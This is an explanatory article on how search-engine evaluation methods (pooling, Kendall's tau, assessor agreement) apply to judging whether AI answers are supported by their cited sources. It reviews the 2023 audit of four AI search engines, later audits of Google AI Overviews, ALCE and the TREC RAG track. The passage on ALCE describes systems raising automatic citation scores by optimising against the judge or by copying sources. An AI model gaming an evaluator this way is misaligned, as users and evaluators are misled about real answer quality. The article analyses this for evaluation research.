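# Using the methods of search-engine evaluation to test whether AI answers are supported by their sources

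## How search engines are tested, and what it means for a source to support an answer

Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, use test collections to compare search systems. A test collection contains a fixed set of documents, a set of questions or information needs (topics), and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic, meaning that they help to answer it. Every system searches the same documents for the same topics, so a difference in score comes from the systems and not from the material.

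Since 2023, researchers have applied these methods to systems that use a language model to write an answer and attach citations to its sentences. Evaluators want to know whether the cited sources support those sentences, and a relevance judgment is not enough to determine that. The methods also rest on assumptions that researchers spent decades checking on ranked lists of documents, and it isn't obvious that they hold for generated answers.

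### Test collections and pooling

The standard design for testing search engines goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, who worked at Cranfield in England. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes the two collections that carry the Cranfield name. For Cranfield I, Cleverdon compared four ways of indexing 18,000 papers by running 1,200 questions against each index. Each question had one target paper, and a search succeeded if it retrieved that paper. Cranfield II was smaller, with 1,400 documents and 221 questions, but its relevance judgments were far better. For about 200 recent papers, Cleverdon asked the author to write down the question behind the paper and to rate each of its references for relevance to that question. His students then checked every document against every question and sent the question's author any other documents that might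 be relevant. As a result, all 309,400 pairs of question and document had a relevance judgment.

Nobody can judge every document in a large collection against every topic. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation campaign that the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. Its 1999 collection, TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, or some 26 million document-topic pairs. Human assessors judge roughly two pairs a minute, according to an estimate that Sanderson cites, so one person would need more than 27,000 eight-hour days to judge them all. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) reports that TREC's assessors judged 86,830 pairs, about one in 300. The organisers chose those pairs by pooling, in which assessors read only the documents that the participating systems ranked near the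 top.

In an invented example of the procedure, the topic is "Do heat pumps work in very cold weather?", the collection holds 1,000 documents, and three systems each return a ranked list of five of them.

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d2 | d8 |
| 2 | d2 | d6 | d2 |
| 3 | d3 | d1 | d9 |
| 4 | d4 | d7 | d6 |
| 5 | d5 | d3 | d10 |

The organisers pool to depth three, meaning they collect the top three documents from each system. These nine results include duplicates, so the pool holds only six documents: d1, d2, d3, d6, d8 and d9. An assessor reads these six without knowing which system returned which, and marks d1, d2 and d6 as relevant. The other 997 documents in the collection count as not relevant, three because the assessor rejected them and 994 because nobody read them.

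A common score is average precision. Each relevant document gets a value equal to the share of documents from the top of the list down to its rank that are relevant, or zero if the system never returned it. The score is the average of these values over all the relevant documents. System B has its three relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3 and scores 1.00. System A has d1 and d2 at ranks 1 and 2 but misses d6, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. System C has d2 at rank 2 and d6 at rank 4 but misses d1, so it scores (1/2 + 2/4 + 0)/3 = 0.33. A real campaign averages each system's scores over every topic and ranks the systems by the result, called mean average precision (MAP).

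Pooling assumes that all the systems draw on one shared, finite set of items. That is why a single judgment of d2 serves A, B and C, and why it will serve any system that someone builds later. It also assumes that the unjudged documents are mostly not relevant. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, give the reasoning: if the pool takes the top documents from enough runs, and the runs are diverse enough, it will contain the vast majority of the relevant documents. (A run is the complete output of one system for all topics.)

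Suppose a team builds System D a year later, and it returns d11, d2, d12, d1 and d6, in that order. Nobody has judged d11 or d12, so they count as not relevant. D scores (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3 = 0.53 and comes third, behind A. But d11 and d12 may be excellent documents that the three older systems could not find. If an assessor reads them and marks them relevant, the topic has five relevant documents, and D moves from third place to first, with scores of 1.00 for D, 0.60 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.20 for C.

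Researchers usually measure how far two such rankings agree with Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems and check whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. With *n* systems, *P* pairs in the same order and *Q* pairs in opposite order,

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The old ranking of the four systems is B, A, D, C and the new one is D, B, A, C. Of the six pairs, B–A, B–C, A–C and D–C keep their order, while B–D and A–D flip, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Without ties, the share of flipped pairs is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs flipped. Tau gives a flip between the two best systems the same weight as a flip between the two worst, which matters if you only want to know which system is best.

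### Are pools fair to systems outside them?

There is some basis for worrying that pooling misses relevant documents, as it did for System D. The early TREC pools went down to rank 100. Sanderson reports that Donna Harman had assessors check ranks 101 to 200 as well, and they found 11% more relevant documents for a sample of the TREC-2 runs and topics, and 21% more for TREC-3. Justin Zobel found in a 1998 paper that the number *n* of relevant documents grows with the pool depth *p* roughly as $n = Cp^s - 1$, where *C* and *s* are constants. He extrapolated that pools of depth 500 would turn up about twice as many relevant documents as pools of depth 100.

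The judgments were therefore far from complete. Zobel asked whether this harmed a system that had not contributed to the pool, and his method became the standard test, known as the leave-one-out or "leave out uniques" test. The tester removes from the judgments every relevant document that only one participating system brought into the pool, as if that system had never taken part, then scores the system again to see how much its score drops.

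In the heat pump example, only System B contributed d6; C also returned it, but at rank 4, below the cut. Without d6, the relevant documents are d1 and d2, B scores (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, and A overtakes it with 1.00. Including d6 had raised B's score by 20% and put it first. A collection whose rankings changed this way would be useless for testing new systems.

The TREC collections were different. Soboroff and Awad report that, for TREC-5, Zobel found that a run's unique documents raised its score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. For TREC-3, the average was 2.2%. The missing relevant documents were also spread evenly over the runs, though not over the topics. Topics with many known relevant documents tended to have many unknown ones as well. A pool can therefore miss many relevant documents and still rank systems fairly, if each system loses about as much as the others. But recall, the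 share of all relevant documents that a system found, is still too high when computed from such a pool, because the relevant documents that every system missed are not counted.

Removing one run at a time has a weakness, because research groups usually submit several versions of the same system, and the remaining versions keep most of the removed run's documents in the pool. Later evaluators therefore remove all of a team's runs at once. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) reports both tests for a campaign in which systems searched Chinese, Persian and Russian news with English queries. Leaving out single runs gave a tau close to 0.99. Leaving out whole teams still gave high values, 0.98 for a measure of the top 20 documents and 0.95 for recall in the top 1,000.

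A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the test can only simulate the absence of systems that existed when the organisers built the collection. A new kind of system might find relevant documents that none of them could. In the late 2010s many researchers suspected this of neural retrieval models, which match texts by learned representations of meaning more than by shared words. To check, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin took TREC-8, by then more than twenty years old, and pooled the top 50 documents from five new runs, three of them neural, and from 52 old runs that had never contributed to the pools. This produced 3,842 documents that no one had judged. TREC assessors read them all and found 158 relevant ones, with none for 18 of the 50 topics. Adding the new judgments hardly changed the ranking of all 134 runs, with a tau between the old and new rankings of 0.993 for mean average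 precision and 0.999 for precision in the top ten.

Pooling does not always work this well. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, tested it on a newer collection, the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track. They built pools only ten documents deep from a random half of the traditional, word-matching runs, and used them to score the remaining traditional runs and the neural ones. They repeated this ten times and compared the rankings with those from the full set of judgments. For document retrieval, the average tau was 0.68 on a measure of the top ten results. On a measure that looks only at the position of the first relevant document, it was −0.19, slightly worse than the 0 expected from a random ordering. Pools built from half of the neural runs gave 0.85 and 0.84 on the same two measures.

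The two results are compatible. The TREC-8 pools were 100 deep and drew on 71 runs, including some in which people searched by hand and found many documents that every automatic system missed. Yilmaz and colleagues started with eleven traditional runs and used about half of them. So a pool's fairness depends on its depth and on the variety of systems that contributed to it, and researchers have to check it for each collection.

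Judging more documents doesn't help either if the selection is biased. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees describes experiments with a method that keeps drawing documents from whichever runs have been most productive so far. On one topic, a single run supplied a third of the relevant documents the method found, to the exclusion of other runs. In a test with about 300 judgments per topic, one run dropped eleven places in the ranking by precision in the top ten, even though that ranking had a tau of 0.937 with the ranking from the full collection. Voorhees concludes that a collection needs an unbiased set of relevant documents, which is not the same as the largest possible set.

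### What happens when assessors disagree

This section has so far treated the assessor's judgment as final, but it was clear very early that another assessor would have judged differently. In a test that Gull published in 1956, two groups judged relevance for the same 98 requests, and their judgments differed widely because they had read the requests differently. After this, Cleverdon decided to centralise the judgments for his own collections.

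Raw agreement is a poor measure of the problem, since most documents in a pool are not relevant. Two assessors who say "not relevant" nearly every time, without reading anything, will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two assessors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

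$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Lawrie and colleagues published counts that can be used to calculate kappa for a real case. For twelve Chinese topics, a second assessor judged the same pooled documents as the official assessor. The table below merges the four grades of relevance into two.

| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant |
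|---|---|---|
| Official assessor: relevant | 300 | 337 |
| Official assessor: not relevant | 96 | 8,410 |

The assessors agreed on 8,710 of 9,143 documents, so $p_o$ is 0.953. The official assessors marked 7.0% of the documents relevant and the second assessors 4.3%. By chance they would both say "relevant" for 0.070 × 0.043 of the documents and both say "not relevant" for 0.930 × 0.957, so $p_e$ is 0.893. Kappa is then (0.953 − 0.893)/(1 − 0.893), or about 0.56, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement, even though the assessors agreed on 95% of the documents. The older literature often uses a cruder measure called overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors called relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. Here that is 300/733, or 0.41.

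In her classic 2000 paper, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Ellen Voorhees tested whether disagreement between assessors ruins the comparison of systems. The main experiment used the TREC-4 topics. Each topic had a primary assessor, and two more people judged it independently. Fourteen assessors took part in all, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide on the study. The extra assessors judged only part of the pool, consisting of up to 200 of the documents that the primary assessor had called relevant and a sample of 200 that the primary assessor had rejected. The overlap between any two assessors was between 0.42 and 0.49, meaning that they agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either of them thought relevant.

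Voorhees then built alternative sets of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic. There are $3^m$ possible sets for *m* topics, or about 7 × 10²³ for 50 topics, so she drew a sample. She scored every system with each sampled set and compared the rankings. The mean tau between them was 0.938, according to NIST's *Consistency*, another slide on the study. This means that about 3% of the pairs of systems changed places. The result was similar with other query sets, measures and kinds of assessor, and with group judgments instead of individual ones.

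Assessors can disagree about half of the relevant documents and still agree about which systems are better, for two reasons. First, a strict assessor applies the same standard to every system, so rejecting a borderline document lowers the score of every system that returned it. Second, scores are averaged over many topics. On a single topic, one judgment can change the ranking. If a second assessor in the heat pump example rejects d6, the relevant documents are again just d1 and d2, and A beats B. Over fifty topics, such changes mostly cancel out, provided that they don't all hurt the same system.

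Later work mostly supports the finding. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on the 2019 Deep Learning collection. Its topics are bare search queries, without the explanatory text of older TREC topics, so assessors had to guess what the person wanted. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", one annotator accepted passages that merely placed the airport near Paris, while another wanted travel details and rejected most of the pool. Kappa between the original and new assessors was only about 0.3, even with relevance reduced to yes or no. The rankings still agreed, with a tau between 0.88 and 0.90. In a table of earlier studies, the paper gives Voorhees's correlation as 0.89, lower than NIST's figure, which would mean that 5% or 6% of the pairs changed places.

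The systems that moved most in that study contained a large language model or had learned from one. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one popular collection have tuned some systems to the opinions of its original assessors. If so, disagreement between assessors is no longer neutral noise for those systems.

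The campaign with Chinese, Persian and Russian news shows how much the averaging matters. Lawrie and colleagues re-ranked the systems using the second assessors' judgments on only twelve Chinese, eight Persian and eight Russian topics.

| Language | Topics | Kappa (relevant or not) | Tau between rankings, top 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 12 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
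| Persian | 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

For Persian, more than one in six pairs of systems swapped places. Three languages with a handful of topics each are too few to tell whether this was due to the poor agreement or the small number of topics, and it was probably some of both. But the claim that disagreement doesn't matter is clearly too strong as a general rule.

At TREC-8, system rankings also stayed stable when assessors judged short answers to factual questions instead of whole documents. Several assessors judged the answers to each question, and the rankings from different combinations of assessors had a mean tau of 0.963, according to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*. This task is closer to judging generated answers, but the answers were short strings, the questions had fairly definite right answers, and no one had to compare the answers with a citation.

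All of these results support only the reliability of rankings. According to NIST slides on the Cranfield tradition, its scores are relative, so they show which system is better but not how good any of them is. In the Chinese data above, the second assessors found 38% fewer relevant documents than the official assessors did. Using their judgments, a statement such as "7% of the pooled documents are relevant" would have become "4%", even though most of the ranking held. This matters more for AI answers than it did for search engines, because readers of an audit often want an absolute figure for the share of citations that support the answers.

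### Support, relevance and truth

To judge citations, assessors need a definition of when a source supports a sentence. The most careful one is "Attributable to Identified Sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Its core is a test that anyone can apply. Given a sentence *s* and the source *P* that the system cited for it, the assessor asks whether it is right to say "According to *P*, *s*."

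Rashkin and colleagues' running example is a conversation about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks how old he was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that "he was 25 years old". No one can check that sentence on its own, because "he" could be anyone and the occasion is missing. The annotator first decides whether the sentence is interpretable in context, then works out its full meaning: George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The paper calls this full meaning the "explicature", a term from linguistics. The annotator tests the explicature, rather than the original sentence, against the source.

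In the formal definition, the source *P* must be an identified part of a larger body of text *K*, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia, and the system must have supplied it along with the sentence *s*. The sentence also has a time *t*, because a claim like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true on some dates and not on others. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

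The definition deliberately leaves open who counts as a generic hearer and how confident that person has to be. The passage that Rashkin and colleagues use for Harrison gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and says that his debut solo album appeared in November 1968, but it doesn't give his age. The reader has to subtract the years, notice that his birthday falls before November, and assume that "his" album means Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues count this as support. In another of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence to be checked says that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy. Reasonable people may disagree about how much a reader can infer or already know before the source no longer counts as support.

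The Harrison sentence and passage are enough to show how support differs from relevance and from truth. Suppose the topic is the user's question about Harrison's age, with two changes to the example: the system writes 27 instead of 25, and a misprint in the passage gives his year of birth as 1941.

| Age in the sentence | Birth year in the passage | Passage relevant to the topic? | Sentence supported by the passage? | Sentence true? |
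|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1943 | yes | yes | yes |
| 27 | 1943 | yes | no | no |
| 27 | 1941 | yes | yes | no |
| 25 | 1941 | yes | no | yes |

The relevance column never changes, because the passage is about the right man and the right album and would be useful to a searcher with this question whatever the system writes. A relevance judgment therefore cannot show that the system got the age wrong. A passage can also support a sentence without being relevant to the question. If the user had asked which instruments appear on the album, the original passage would be little help, but it would support the sentence about his age just as well.

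The last two rows show that support is different from truth. Because of the misprint, the source supports the false sentence but not the true one. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and leave the quality of the source to other methods that an evaluator can use alongside theirs. TREC's practice is similar. Soboroff and Awad explain that the assessor checks whether the cited document is relevant and whether it supports the sentence, but does not look for other supporting documents or try to establish whether the sentence is true. This makes the job feasible, since the assessor needs only the sentence and the cited document. It also means that a system can get a perfect score for support by accurately repeating bad sources.

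### Three assumptions

Relevance is a relation between a topic and a document, support between a sentence and a source, and truth between a sentence and the world. Evaluators who judge relevance look at documents that existed before any system ran, while those who judge support look at a sentence and citation that a system has just produced. This difference makes three assumptions of search-engine evaluation less secure.

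One is that items can be pooled. In the heat pump example, the systems returned many of the same documents, so the nine slots held only six different documents to judge. This overlap makes pooling practical. Two systems that search the same fixed collection may well cite the same document, but they will seldom write the same sentence about it, so an assessor who judges support has to read each system's output more or less separately.

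Judgments can also be reused. A researcher can still score a new search engine on TREC-8 because the documents it returns are the same ones that assessors read in 1999. Soboroff and Awad write that newly generated answers can't be matched against already judged ones, and they call this a barrier to research that relies on data. Evaluators have had to test whether some of the old judgments can still be used for new answers.

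The last is that disagreement between assessors does not change the ranking of systems. Assessors might agree more easily on support than on relevance, since they have both texts in front of them and do not have to guess what an unknown searcher wanted, but how well they agree has to be measured. Even if agreement is high, Voorhees's result holds only if the disagreements affect all systems about equally. Suppose that one system copies sentences almost word for word from its sources, while another combines several facts and draws conclusions, as in the Harrison example. A strict assessor and a lenient one will give the first system similar scores but may give the second very different ones, and averaging over more topics will not remove that difference.

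## The 2023 audit of four AI search engines: judging each answer on its own

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, one of the earliest and most cited audits of AI search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent the same queries to four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Each product searched the live web in its own way, and the audit used no test collection. Liu and colleagues paid people to check the answers against the cited pages. They collected the answers between late February and late March 2023, and left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither put citations in its answers at the time.

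### What the raters did

The 1,450 queries were deliberately drawn from a wide range of sources. Seven hundred were real Google searches, sorted into seven groups by the kind of answer Wikipedia offers (a paragraph, a list, a table or nothing). The other 750 came in five sets of 150: essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?"; debate questions written by a language model; how-to searches such as "cut avocado"; and two sets from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One Reddit set used old posts. For the other, Liu and colleagues watched the forum and submitted each new post to the products as soon as it appeared, so that no product could find and copy the forum's replies.

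The 34 raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and first had to pass a trial on five answers. An answer with citations took them about four minutes, in three steps:

1. The rater read the query and the answer, without its citations, and rated on five-point scales whether the answer was fluent and whether it was helpful.
2. The rater unticked any sentence that needed no source. Very few qualified. The guidelines required a source even for "The sky is blue", because readers differ in what they find obvious, and exempted mainly questions, commands and remarks by the system about itself.
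3. The rater opened the cited pages and decided, with the "According to *P*, *s*" test of Rashkin and colleagues, whether each citation gave its sentence full, partial or no support. If a sentence had several citations, the rater also decided whether the pages taken together supported it fully.

Most answers had only one rater. For a sample of 250, Liu and colleagues collected three sets of judgments, and pairs of raters agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence and 82.2% of the time on whether a sentence's citations jointly did. They don't report kappa, but it can be roughly estimated. If raters could only say yes or no, and said yes to about three quarters of the citations, they would agree on 62% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.53. Using three grades instead of two would lower the chance agreement and raise kappa somewhat. The estimate is close to the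 0.56 for the relevance of the Chinese news documents that Lawrie and colleagues had judged twice. Seeing both the sentence and its source doesn't seem to have made agreement much easier for Liu's raters.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues define citation recall as the share of sentences that are fully supported by their combined citations, counting only sentences that need a source. If one of these sentences has no citations, it counts as unsupported.

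Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Let $N$ be the number of citations in an answer, $T_{fs}$ the number that fully support their sentence, and $T_{ps}$ the number of partially supporting citations that earn credit. Then

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

A partially supporting citation earns credit only if the sentence's citations together fully support it and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels." Suppose it cites page A, which mentions only cardiovascular health, and page B, which mentions only cholesterol. Together the pages support the whole sentence, so both citations count, and precision and recall are both 100%. If the system had cited only page A, precision and recall would both be zero.

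Under this rule, adding a better source can lower precision. If the system adds page C, which covers both benefits, C fully supports the sentence by itself, so A and B lose their credit and precision falls to one third.

Citation precision and citation recall take their names from retrieval evaluation. Citation precision corresponds fairly closely to precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. Citation recall corresponds less closely to recall, because its denominator is the number of sentences in the system's own answer. In a test collection, recall uses the same list of relevant documents for every system on a given topic. With citation recall, a system that writes only one sentence and supports it fully with citations scores 100%, however much it leaves out.

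### Results from March 2023

Raters gave the answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for helpfulness. But on average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The last column below gives the word overlap between the answers' sentences and the passages that raters identified as supporting them, measured by BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

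| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (1–5) | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

The widely quoted average recall of 51.5% doesn't describe any of the four products well. YouChat often gave no citations, which lowered the average; the other three had a mean recall of 65%. NeevaAI's scores rest on a different set of questions, because it declined to answer 22.7% of the queries while the others answered nearly all of them. Recall also varied with the kind of question, averaging 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions.

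Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and helpfulness, and write that the answers that seem more helpful are often the ones with inaccurate citations. The coefficient can be recomputed from just the four rows of the table, one for each product. It shows that the products people found more helpful had less precise citations, but it doesn't show whether the more helpful answers *within* a product were also cited less precisely. The same four rows give a much weaker correlation, −0.53, between helpfulness and citation recall.

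Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, and a page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

### Later audits of commercial products

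These numbers are for the products as they were in March 2023. Larger, more recent audits have tested newer systems, but few measured the same thing.

Two studies from 2025 tested AI tools on news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the article that a quoted passage came from. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Because this tests finding a source, a tool could fail it even if it supported every sentence it wrote. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* is closer to the 2023 audit because people judged the answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The trade site Journalism.co.uk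 reported in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. For Gemini, the share with significant problems was 76%. These are shares of whole answers, so they can't be converted into citation recall or precision.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the search results. Three groups tested them within a year, all with automatic judges.

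The AI company Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, ran 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending searches to Google over 40 days in March and April and got 7,583 Overviews. The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split these into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the cited pages. For 7.0% of the claims no cited page addressed the matter, for 2.7% a page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4% the pages conflicted with one another. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September and checked the statements in the answers with HallOumi, Oumi's classifier for deciding whether a text supports a claim.

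| Audit | Questions | Items judged | Judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | short factual questions | correct answers | HallOumi | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | trending searches | single claims | Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | health questions | statements with a citation | HallOumi | 47.1% |

The Oumi figure, which comes from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, counts a correct answer as unsupported if the linked pages don't fully back it up. Long answers are more likely to fail this test because they contain more claims. Xu and colleagues found about 13 claims per Overview, so if 89% of claims have support and unsupported claims occur at random, only about 22% of Overviews would be fully supported. Because counting answers gives such different results from counting claims, it would be a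 mistake to conclude that Google's citations got much better in the spring and then much worse by September.

In the other two audits, Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the claim being checked. A correct claim with its citation in the wrong place therefore passes Xu's test but fails Agnoli's. Agnoli and colleagues also excluded 4,996 uncited factual statements from their 47.1% rate. Under the 2023 definition of recall, these would count as failures and the rate would fall to about 33%.

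The support rate also depends on the judge. HallOumi found support for 54% of a set of 100 statements, while people found support for 67% of the same set. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this difference and estimated a support rate of 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. They suggest that their questions were also harder than those of Xu and colleagues, which is surely true, since more than a third of the Overviews in the earlier audit answered sports searches. But in their own data the support rate fell only from 52% for the simplest health questions to 46% for the most complex ones, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

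Comparisons within one audit are more reliable. Oumi used the same questions before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of correct answers that were not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%, even though more answers were correct. Google objected that the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reports. Agnoli and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between the share of supported statements in an Overview and its score for accuracy and completeness on criteria written by physicians.

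### Why a later system cannot join the comparison

Even if all auditors used the same definitions and the same judge, they would lack the shared documents that a test collection depends on. Liu and colleagues published their judgments, but a new system will mostly cite other pages, so hardly any of those judgments can be reused to evaluate it.

There isn't much material for a pool either. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a study in which Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. The average overlap between their sources (the pages two systems share divided by all the pages either uses) was below 0.2. If two systems each cited eight pages, that would mean they shared at most two. Grossman and colleagues also found that the sources changed when they repeated a query. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out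 that Liu and colleagues did not measure this variation, so part of the difference between two products could be due to chance.

Suppose someone runs a new product on the same 1,450 queries today and finds a citation recall of 75%, against 68.7% for perplexity.ai in 2023. The new product may be better at citing, but the web has also changed, and the Reddit questions that were new in March 2023 have long had replies that a search engine can find. The new raters may also be more lenient than the old ones. In a test collection, a lenient assessor raises every system's score, so the ranking mostly stays the same. Here, lenient raters would raise only the new product's score. To separate these causes, the tester would need to run the 2023 product again on today's web or give the new product the web of 2023.

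Even rechecking old judgments against the same links can fail. In *L-MARS* (2025), a study of a system that answers legal questions, a human rater tried to open 20 cited pages that the automatic judge had reached earlier, and 15 were unreachable. Some of those pages may still have existed, because the rater and the judge used different software to fetch them.

### ALCE: fixed documents and an automatic judge

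A month after the audit appeared, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) proposed ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that avoids most of these problems. It has 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. For two of the datasets, systems must search a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For the third, again made up of "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, they search 899 million passages from the web. Systems built years later can therefore search the same documents.

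The system will still write new sentences, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. Its output $\phi(p, s)$ is 1 if it classifies text $p$ as implying sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. To compute citation recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a sentence into one text $C$, and the sentence scores 1 if $\phi(C, s) = 1$. A sentence can therefore score 1 when its passages support it together, even if none does alone.

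Precision is harder, since the model answers only yes or no and cannot recognise partial support. Gao and colleagues therefore test what happens when a citation is removed. A citation $c$ is "irrelevant" if it doesn't imply the sentence by itself and the remaining citations still do without it:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

In ALCE, a citation scores 1 if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. For the cycling sentence with pages A and B, this gives the same result as the human rule, because removing either page breaks the support. The results differ if the sentence also cites page D, which, like A, mentions only the heart. Under the human rule, all three citations count, since each supports part of the sentence and none supports all of it. In ALCE, A is irrelevant because B and D are enough, and D is irrelevant because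 A and B are enough. Only B counts, so precision drops from 100% to 33%.

Gao and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings for three systems, on questions from two of the datasets. Kappa between ALCE and the raters was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The raters agreed with only 66% of ALCE's judgments that a citation was irrelevant, and most of the disagreements were due to partial support. The average scores from ALCE and the raters were much closer. On the Wikipedia questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 75.3% according to ALCE and 74.7% according to the raters, and both methods ranked the three systems in the same order.

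The one larger discrepancy came from a version of ChatGPT that wrote four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. Its recall was 8.6 points higher than ordinary ChatGPT's by ALCE's automatic measure, but only 4.6 points higher when human raters measured it. On the Reddit questions, the raters confirmed most of the gain. Still, when developers optimise against a fixed automatic judge, some of the improvement can be in the judge's scores rather than in how well the sources support the answers.

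An even simpler way to score high is to copy the source. Gao and colleagues tried a system that returns the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result. It reached 98.7% on both recall and precision, but contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. This is an extreme version of Bing Chat's behaviour. Because copying can score so well, ALCE also measures correctness, using reference answers from the datasets.

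Later studies have reused ALCE, which they could not do with the 2023 audit. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine studies that reused it and found only one other benchmark used more than once. Small entailment models also remain competitive as judges. The judge in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, took first place among the submitted entries in a 2026 contest for automatic judges of cited reports. It simply checks each cited sentence against its first available source. Its ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.558 with the human ranking, so it still put about 22% of the pairs in the wrong order.

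## The TREC retrieval-augmented generation track: support judged on a fixed collection

ALCE gave every system the same documents but replaced human raters with a classifier. In 2024, the yearly TREC campaign added a task, or "track", that combined a fixed collection with human assessors from NIST. The track tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and a language model writes an answer from them. It is the most direct attempt so far to judge citations using the traditional test-collection design.

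### The collection, the topics and the answers

The documents come from MS MARCO, a large set of web pages that Microsoft released for research on search. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers prepared them. They removed near-duplicates, which left 10.96 million of 11.96 million pages, and split each page into overlapping passages of ten sentences, starting a new one every five sentences. This produced 113,520,750 passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, each with a permanent identifier.

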